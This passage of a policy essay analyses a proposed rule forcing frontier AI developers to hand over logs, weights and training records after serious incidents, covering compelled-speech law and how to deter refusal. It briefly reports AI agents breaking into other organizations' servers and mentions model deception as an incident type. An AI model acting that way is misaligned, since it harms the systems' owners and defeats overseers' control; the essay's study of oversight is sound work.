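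The definition of a serious incident also matters, because courts would probably apply strict scrutiny to a law with a trigger that depends on what a model says, such as "harmful misinformation". Under that test the government must show a compelling interest and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass. A trigger such as unauthorized entry into someone else's computer doesn't depend on what a model says. Instructions for making a biological weapon are a harder case. Mark and Scher think they would count as speech but that a narrow safety rule aimed at them could survive, because the Supreme Court has accepted preventing terrorism as a compelling interest.

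### Compelled speech

Courts defer most to the government when it requires a business to state plain facts about what it sells. The Ohio lawyer Philip Zauderer advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about his services, was reasonably related to preventing deception, and didn't burden him unduly.

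The justices limited that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Five justices held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The majority also refused to give licensed professionals less protection as a class, since a state could then reduce a group's speech rights just by requiring a license. Congress therefore couldn't justify compelling a statement from an AI developer merely because the developer holds a license.

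*X Corp. v. Bonta* (9th Cir. 2024) concerned a California law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. The companies had to state whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, provide any definitions, and supply statistics on the posts they had flagged. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day. A trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer* because it only required companies to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because a company that explains what it considers hate speech is taking a position on a political controversy rather than describing a product for sale.

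The panel suggested that California could instead have required companies to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. This is close to the distinction between disclosing a log and writing an explanation of it. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) points out that X had not appealed the part of the law requiring companies to post their terms of service, so that duty stayed in force. Goldman thought that part also had serious constitutional defects.

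The same appeals court reached a different result on drug prices. Oregon requires manufacturers that sharply raise the price of an expensive drug to report their costs, profits and reasons to a state agency, which publishes the reports but generally leaves out trade secrets. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), two of the three judges treated the reports as commercial speech, even though companies had to write a narrative about their pricing decisions. They upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point because he thought the state was making companies defend their pricing strategy. The majority also rejected a takings claim against the law as written, and by then the agency had never published anything that a company had marked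 as a trade secret. The full court declined to rehear the case, and PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade group, asked the Supreme Court to hear it.

The court drew the line more clearly on November 9, 2026, in a challenge to two California climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it held that requiring them to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or to assess their own financial risk from climate change, was probably unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority calling the risk reports "subjective ideological assessments". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges contrasted factual reporting about past emissions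 with predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm. The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges dissented in part.

### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 is the first of these disclosure laws to put AI training in front of the Ninth Circuit. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data. It must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law has no exemption for small companies or for models with published weights, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

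xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in late 2025. It argued that California was compelling it to speak and that the law was too vague to follow. It also brought a takings claim, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect, so the state was destroying its trade secrets without paying. California replied that the summaries are factual product disclosures and that xAI had not named a single secret it would have to publish.

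On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He faulted xAI for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he wrote that the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). As the law firm Jones Walker warns in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), he did not hold the law constitutional.

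xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, where Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in effect. One supporter of the state is a free speech organization, Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its argument that courts should review transparency laws leniently when they give the public accurate information about commercial products.

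If California loses, the ruling would threaten the proposed license condition less than it would threaten laws that require publication. AB 2013 makes developers write something for the public before anything has gone wrong, whereas the condition would require them to give existing files to investigators, in confidence, after an accident. A win for xAI on vagueness would be more concerning, since the condition also depends on definitions such as "serious incident" and "training records".

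### Files, facts and opinions

A developer has a weak compelled speech claim against a demand for existing records. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected such a claim from a lawyer who didn't want to identify clients on a tax form that reports large cash payments. The judges reasoned that the government wanted the facts for its own use and wasn't making him spread a message. If that were compelled speech, most subpoenas and tax returns would be too. The same reasoning applies to a demand for logs, test results or weights.

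Requiring a new report of plain facts, such as the time of the incident and the model version, also looks safe. These facts concern a company's own operations even more directly than the emissions data that the Ninth Circuit let California collect. Requiring a developer to report what its customers did with the model would be riskier, because the court objected to making companies report on other people's conduct.

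The greatest free speech risk comes from requiring the developer to write opinions. SB 53 requires a report to include the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For an incident of deception, that could force a company to declare that its own model had materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might reasonably object that people disagree sharply about such risks and that California is making it endorse one side. The state could reply that it is asking about one product and one event, as Oregon did with drug prices, and I expect that reply would work more often than not. A drafter can avoid the dispute by having the developer supply the facts and letting the regulator write its own assessment.

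Requiring engineers to build something new can also raise a compelled speech objection. In 2016 the FBI got a court order telling Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued, among other things, that this was compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the demand, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. A license condition that requires a developer to decrypt a model and run it with its existing tools is less open to that objection than one that requires it to write new software for investigators.

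### Publishing the weights

The license is hardest to defend when a developer wants to publish its model's weights. Selling access to a model over the internet is a service, and governments license many services. Posting weights for anyone to download is roughly what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do with their programs, and requiring permission first restricts publication directly.

If a court treated the weights like a document, the government would face the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which it failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government came closest to meeting that standard in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen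 bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The Hugging Face break-in gives the government a real example of harm by a frontier model, but nobody died, and it probably wouldn't meet the standard.

Mark and Scher think the government could avoid that standard by using a licensing process with proper safeguards instead of an outright ban. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was near. They argue that published weights would similarly strengthen dangerous groups. But the *Holder* majority stressed that the law covered only help coordinated with those groups and did not restrict independent speech. Anyone can download weights from a public website, including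 researchers looking for flaws.

A better precedent for regulators involves files for 3D-printed guns. In 2015 a federal judge in Texas refused to block export rules that kept the company Defense Distributed from posting the files online. He assumed that the files were speech but thought the government was regulating them because of what they could be used to make. That reasoning would fit model weights fairly well, but it comes from one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

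Congress could also avoid most of this dispute by requiring disclosure after an incident without requiring a license to publish. Once the weights are public, an investigator can download them, and the developer has few logs of the model's use because other people run it on their own machines. That leaves the training and test records for the developer to disclose. A statute could require any developer that publishes a model above a computing threshold to keep those records and produce them after a serious incident, enforced by court orders and fines. The government would lose the threat of revoking a license, but that threat is weak once copies are in circulation.

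If Congress required a license for publishing weights, it should follow *Freedman* closely. The law would state objective criteria and a short deadline, after which the developer could publish. An agency that wanted to stop publication would have to go to court and carry the burden of proof.

### Punishing a company's views

A regulator might demand files from a developer because of what the company has said or the political views its models express. Officials care about those views. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards including "ideological neutrality". Critics saw a similar motive behind AB 587. AEI quotes the writer Mike Masnick, who called the law's transparency rules "a weapon to pressure companies" into moderating content the state disliked.

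The First Amendment forbids regulators from retaliating against speech even when they have a legitimate reason to act. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's top insurance regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Some of the violations were real. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA had stated a valid claim, because an official can't use her enforcement powers to suppress speech she dislikes.

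Proving retaliation is difficult, though. A company generally has to show that its speech was a reason for the agency's action, but the agency can win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. The Supreme Court set a stricter rule for arrests in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019). A person who claims that police arrested him for his speech usually loses if they had probable cause, unless he can show that they left other people alone in the same situation. If courts applied that rule to AI licenses, a real break-in would defeat most retaliation claims, and a developer would need evidence that the regulator had ignored similar incidents at other companies.

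The law can make that evidence available by requiring the agency to publish a short notice of every serious incident reported to it, stating whether it demanded files. Requiring the same set of logs after every qualifying incident would also give officials less room to single out a critic. Demands for training records need a tighter limit, because these records can show how a developer shaped its model's answers on abortion or immigration. Investigators looking into a break-in don't need that material, and the statute should bar the agency from demanding it.

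## Enforcing the condition against a firm that refuses

The proposal's last premise is that a developer facing the penalty would rather disclose than pay. Whether this is true depends mostly on whether the penalty is larger than the developer's expected losses from disclosure, and whether the developer believes the regulator will impose it.

### When refusing pays

Let H be the harm a company expects from disclosure, including lawsuits, fines, lost customers and exposed secrets. Let P be the penalty it expects for refusing. The company will suffer some of H even if it refuses, because a court may get the files anyway and a regulator may treat the refusal as evidence of fault. Let *a* be that share of H. The company comes out ahead by refusing when

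P + *a*H < H, which is the same as P < (1 − *a*)H.

OpenAI, for example, closed November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, or about $137 million a day, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The July FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for most violations, $1 million a day, equals about ten minutes of that revenue. The bill's maximum for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day, equals less than two hours of it.

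Suppose that a developer of this size has had an incident like the hosting company break-in. Its logs would show that managers ignored warnings for weeks, and it expects disclosure to cost $5 billion. If it refuses to disclose, the regulator presumes that the developer failed to contain its agent, which costs the developer $2.5 billion. In every column of the table except the last, the developer holds out for 90 days.

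| Penalty during the refusal | Cost over 90 days | Refusing pays if disclosure would cost more than | Days until the penalty outweighs the savings on a $5 billion secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $90 million | $180 million | 2,500 |
| $10 million a day | $900 million | $1.8 billion | 250 |
| Full suspension, about $137 million a day | $12.3 billion | $24.7 billion | 18 |

Under the smaller fine, the guilty company pays $90 million plus the $2.5 billion cost of the presumption, and still saves about $2.4 billion by withholding its logs. Under the larger fine, it saves $1.6 billion. If the regulator suspended all its sales, it would lose almost $10 billion by refusing.

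In this example, the presumption deters refusal much more than the smaller fine does, but it has to be very harsh to work alone. With a fine of $1 million a day, the company gains by refusing unless refusal exposes it to at least 98 percent of the harm it is trying to avoid. With a fine of $10 million a day, the threshold is 82 percent.

Treating refusal as evidence works best on innocent companies. A company should always disclose if the regulator would otherwise presume something worse than the truth. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that when buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. A regulator can't go that far. It could reasonably presume that a developer had failed to contain its agent, but not that a particular executive had covered it up. A guilty company therefore gains by refusing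 when the truth is much worse than anything the regulator may presume.

Even an innocent developer may prefer a fine to handing over its weights, because refusing protects its trade secrets completely. Testing on the developer's premises reduces the harm it would suffer from disclosure, which makes disclosure more attractive without a larger penalty.

P is also an expected cost, so it depends on how likely the company thinks the regulator is to act. If the developer in the example sees a 10 percent chance of a 90-day suspension, its expected cost is $1.2 billion and it refuses to disclose. It would disclose only if it put the chance above about 20 percent.

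Lost revenue is a rough measure of what a suspension costs. The company would save on computing while its product was offline, but some customers would never return. A fall in its share price might hurt the company more than either fine. Landymore reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 1 percent fall from that price would erase $15 billion. A regulator could use investors' reaction as pressure by publishing every refusal, although a damaging disclosure might hurt the share price just as much.

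### How drivers respond

Drunk-driving enforcement provides decades of data on refusal. *Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014), written for the federal highway safety agency, reports figures from 34 states. On average, 24 percent of drivers asked to take a test refused in 2011, up from 22 percent in 2005 and 19 percent in 1987. Newer national figures don't seem to exist, since *Blood Alcohol Concentration (BAC) Test Refusal Penalties* (2025), a review by the nonprofit Responsibility.org, still uses the 2011 average.

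State refusal rates ranged from 1 percent to 82 percent, but not all of that variation is real. Florida had the highest rate and reported only a seventh as many test requests as California, where the rate was 4 percent. Florida has about half of California's population, so it probably left out many drivers who took the test. Namuswe and colleagues also warn that some states estimated their numbers.

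Some evidence suggests that harsher penalties make drivers less likely to refuse an alcohol test. The Responsibility.org review cites a 2005 federal study that found lower refusal rates in states that punish refusing more severely than failing. In most states, refusing brings a license suspension of only 90 to 180 days, and state officials told Namuswe and colleagues that refusals would stay high as long as failing the test carried the heavier penalty. But states with tough refusal laws may also differ in policing or courts, and nobody has shown that stronger refusal penalties reduce drunk-driving crashes.

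Mothers Against Drunk Driving told the Supreme Court in *Birchfield* that criminal penalties reduce refusals to take alcohol tests. The studies it cited mostly show instead that cities convict fewer drunk drivers in states where more drivers refuse, which confirms that refusing often helps drivers avoid conviction.

*Breath test refusals in DWI enforcement* (Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup, 2005) also found that many drivers don't make the calculation. In the five states it examined closely, most of the drivers who refused were first-time offenders, even where taking the test was to their advantage, and they often didn't understand the consequences. Repeat offenders, who know the system, refused more often in many states. A frontier developer with a legal department would behave like the repeat offenders, so the inequality should predict its behavior better than it predicts drivers'.

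Warrants seem to reduce refusals more than penalties do. Police in Phoenix reported that refusals fell from 40 percent to 5 percent after they began getting quick warrants for blood draws. Once a driver knows that a judge will order the test within the hour, refusing gains him nothing, and *a* is close to 1. The same would be true of an AI developer if the regulator could get a court order for the logs quickly, but a company can contest that order for much longer than a driver can delay a blood draw.

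### Losing a permit or a stock listing

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video of the crash. The department later said the footage ended at the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that employees who knew about the dragging never mentioned it. The department received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers on October 24.

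Cruise's fines were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on the company over the years. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal highway safety agency. It also paid a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which brought the total to about $2.1 million. The suspension hurt Cruise much more. The company never resumed driverless service in California, its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

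This is good evidence that a suspension outweighs fines, though the department also considered the cars unsafe and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid. The threat of suspension also failed to make Cruise candid on October 3, when it knew it had permits to lose. Staff who leave something out may expect that nobody will notice, and the inequality assumes that the regulator can recognize a refusal. An AI developer could similarly deliver a log with a day missing. To make gaps visible, the regulator could require developers to file a hash of each day's logs as they record them. This would catch later deletions and edits but not events that the developer never logged.

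The dispute over Chinese audits is a clearer test of denying market access as a penalty. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, but for more than a decade the Chinese authorities kept it from inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms paid the SEC $500,000 each to settle charges over withheld audit papers, and the board still couldn't inspect the firms.

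In December 2020 Congress ordered a ban on trading in any company if the board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 Beijing signed an agreement to allow inspections, and that December the board announced that it had gained complete access.

Beijing also wanted to calm investors during a slump in Chinese technology shares, so the sequence doesn't prove that the threat caused the agreement. But years of requests and small fines had failed before the threat. It was also unusually credible, because the statute set a deadline and enforcement didn't depend on an official's willingness to act. An AI statute could copy this by making a license lapse on a fixed date after a judge upholds the demand, unless the regulator certifies that it has received the files.

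Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would voluntarily delist from the New York Stock Exchange. A developer with a very damaging secret might likewise surrender its license if doing so ended its duty to disclose.

### Companies with little to lose

In late January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and on January 30, two days after announcing its questions, barred the company from processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

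The order protected Italians from further data collection, but it did not itself get the authority the answers it wanted. DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free and earned little in Italy, so losing that market cost it little, and P in the inequality was close to zero.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had even less success with 4chan, an American message board. In April 2025 it required 4chan to hand over information under the Online Safety Act, and it later sent a second demand. It wanted the site's assessment of the risk of illegal content and its worldwide revenue. 4chan answered neither demand, according to Ofcom's provisional decision (2025). Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 and added £100 a day from October 14 for up to 60 days, as Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the news site Digit. Ofcom has confirmed that the daily fine ran for the full 60 days and reached £6,000.

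A company facing a daily fine that stops after 60 days knows how long it has to wait for the fine to stop growing. The request for revenue figures also exposed a drafting problem. The act caps fines at £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but a regulator that can't see the accounts has trouble setting a fine large enough to hurt the company. An AI statute that scales fines to revenue should let the regulator use its own revenue estimate until the company supplies audited figures.

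Larger fines haven't changed 4chan's position. The site has refused to pay another £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. 4chan has no offices or staff in Britain, and it argues that its conduct is lawful in the United States. An American regulator that fined a developer in Beijing would face much the same problem.

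One usual remedy for a company beyond the regulator's reach is to act through companies the regulator can reach. Under British law, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, and a US statute could require cloud companies and app stores to drop an unlicensed model. These companies have much to lose and would probably obey. But users can get around a block, a developer can rent computers in another country, and a cloud company often doesn't know which model a customer is running. Blocking or dropping a model would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the incident.

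The other is a bond, money that a foreign developer would deposit in the United States before receiving a license and lose if it refused to disclose after an incident. This works only if the developer wants a license enough to pay, which is more likely for a company with large American customers than for one that gives its app away.

### The European Union and Mythos

Even when a company wants access to a market, its government may object to disclosure. In spring 2026, several reports suggested that Anthropic had refused to let the European Union test Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Schaefer (2026) wrote in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success.

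IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press briefing on May 11 that officials had met with Anthropic four or five times but had not yet begun talks about access. It is therefore too strong to say that Anthropic declined to give access, though it was clearly slower than OpenAI, which had offered its own hacking model that day.

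The US government was part of the reason. Schaefer reported that US officials opposed wider access on security grounds, and a person familiar with the Commission's plans said that the EU would likely need American approval (Miami Herald, *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*). Around the end of May, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The US export order came on June 12. On July 1 the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). By September 10 ENISA was testing the newer Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

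The Commission could not have compelled anything before August 2, when its powers over general-purpose models took effect. Regnier had warned in May that it would use them to get Mythos if necessary. ENISA received the model about five weeks after the powers took effect, but the end of the export controls on June 30 is at least as good an explanation for the timing.

The Commission's first real test of those powers involves incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, the companies' agents broke into other organizations' systems, and both firms voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts the companies' tests beyond the office's reach. The Commission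 can now fine the companies for withholding information, so their answers should show whether the threat of a large fine can compel disclosure without a license.

A penalty aimed at a company may not work when its government controls the files. Beijing gave way on audits only when its companies faced losses, and it did so through an agreement between regulators. An AI regulator would probably need similar agreements with the governments of the countries where developers keep their weights. Such agreements take years, and either government can withdraw over an unrelated dispute.

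### A model too widely used to suspend

A full suspension is the strongest threat in the table and also the hardest to carry out. If hospitals and banks rely on a developer's model, a suspension harms them first, and the developer knows that the regulator knows this.

The June export order shows that the American government will sometimes force a company to cut off a widely used model anyway. Anthropic had to suspend a model that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its other models stayed online, which limited the damage. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told affected businesses to consider disabling tools built on the two suspended models or switching them to other models.

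The suspension got results within three weeks. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that the government first let trusted American organizations use Mythos again and then lifted most of the remaining limits. According to CMOtech, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and promised designated government partners earlier access to its models, quicker notice of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government was not responding to a refusal to hand over files, so the episode doesn't test the license condition itself, but it suggests that a developer will make real concessions to get one important product back.

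It also shows why a government would hesitate the next time, since each suspension gives foreign customers a reason to buy from someone else. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, treated the order as proof that the United States has a "kill switch" for technology that Europeans depend on, and urged Europe to reduce that dependence.

The obvious remedy is a graduated suspension, which could give essential users time to switch. The regulator might first forbid the developer to sign up new customers, then suspend the feature or model involved in the incident, and order a full stop only if the developer still refused. But the early steps would cost the developer less than a full stop. If the suspended model brings in a quarter of revenue, the developer in the earlier example would lose about $34 million a day and could hold out for 73 days instead of 18. It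 could hold out much longer if customers moved to its other models.

A regulator could also leave existing products alone and block new releases. No hospital would lose a tool it already uses, so the threat is easier to believe. A block could be costly in an industry where customers switch to better models, and Landymore reports that OpenAI's sales stalled largely because its newest model disappointed buyers. But a block won't affect a developer that has just released a model for months, and the model that caused the incident might already be in use. Blocking releases therefore suits a dispute over training records better than one over a model that is still breaking into servers.

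A bond avoids the hesitation because taking the money doesn't interrupt anyone's service. In the $5 billion example, a forfeited bond of $2.5 billion would remove the gain from refusing. The right amount is hard to set because nobody knows before an incident how damaging the files will be, and a bond large enough for OpenAI would bankrupt a smaller developer. An insurer could guarantee the payment for a fee and would then have its own reason to check that the developer kept good logs. Forfeiture would still be a financial punishment, so the rules on civil fines would probably apply.

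Personal liability makes executives weigh the company's $2.4 billion gain against their own risk of prison, not just a company fine. Britain's Online Safety Act lets prosecutors charge managers who refuse to hand over information, according to TechRound. That hasn't helped with 4chan, whose managers are abroad. In the United States, criminal liability would be safest if limited to executives who defy a judge's order. Even then, a company may push the decision down to an employee with less power, and good managers may avoid the job.

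### Records the company no longer has

A developer that deletes its logs may do better than one that refuses to hand them over. Nobody can seize a deleted file later, so the company keeps more of the benefit of secrecy. The penalty for missing records must therefore be at least as severe as the penalty for refusing. Under federal law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is already punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove intent.

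The condition is harder to enforce against a developer that never kept the records. Developers have ordinary business reasons not to keep them, since many customers want their data deleted quickly. When Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Fable 5 model, it acknowledged that the change had "real costs" with customers.

A statute could treat a missing required log as a refusal, with the same license hearing and the same presumption, even if the company lost it by accident. This removes the reward for carelessness, but it will sometimes punish a company for a broken disk. The regulator could reduce the unfairness by accepting other evidence of the same events, such as the victim's server records. It could also require developers to keep a second copy of the riskiest agents' logs with an independent custodian, which would protect the evidence but give thieves another place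 to attack.

### Weights already in circulation

Italy's order did not affect copies of DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had published the model's weights days earlier, so anyone with enough computing power could run it without the company. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services the same week as the order. Suspending a developer's permission to release a model does little to limit its use once thousands of people have it.

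Congress could require cloud companies and model-hosting websites to stop offering a model while its developer withholds records. That would reduce its use among businesses, most of which don't want to run their own servers. But hosts would have trouble recognizing modified copies, because even slight retraining changes the file's hash. The rule would also hurt researchers and companies that rely on the model but have no power over the developer.

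A better target is the developer's next product. A company that publishes one model usually wants to sell services or release another, so the regulator could refuse to license those until the company supplied the training records for the first. This would not work against a developer that publishes one model and shuts down, or one that never wanted an American license.

### Delay

A developer that expects to comply eventually may still refuse at first in order to delay disclosure. After four years, customers may have forgotten the incident, the model may be obsolete, and the people responsible may have left. Delay also lowers P if a court suspends the penalties during the case.

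One remedy is to keep fining the developer while it litigates, and refund the fines if it wins. A developer might then give up a good objection because it can't afford to lose, and courts have long objected to penalties so large that nobody dares to challenge them. A statute could address this by stopping the fines whenever a judge finds the objection substantial, but much would then depend on one early ruling.

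Another option is to have the developer deliver a sealed, encrypted copy of the disputed logs to the court within days. The judge would unseal it only after ruling for the regulator. Litigation would still delay the investigation, but the evidence would be preserved, and the developer couldn't refuse again after losing in court. This suits logs much better than model weights, because a court's computer system is a poor place to store a frontier model.

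### Regulators who can't read what they receive

A developer can also comply but still keep investigators from learning what happened by sending them far more material than they can read. Even METR's investigators could not read all of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office had a unit of 36 people to use its new powers when they took effect. The whole office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU. By comparison, the American audit board sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks in 2022 to review the work of two accounting firms. They examined eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven. The board was able to find these problems because its inspectors knew how to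 recognize a bad audit.

Fees on license holders could pay for a similar staff, as fees on listed companies and brokers pay for the audit board's. Hiring would still be difficult, because most people who can read a frontier developer's training records work for frontier developers, at salaries no agency can match. Borrowing staff from those companies creates conflicts of interest. Hiring outside evaluators such as METR would help, but developers also give these groups voluntary access, which the evaluators may not want to lose.

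Indexed logs and a company representative who must answer questions would make the files easier to read, but a developer could still hide damaging information in a badly labeled folder. The regulator would need the power to treat an unusable delivery as a refusal, subject to the same quick hearing, and at least a few staff who can tell whether a delivery is usable.
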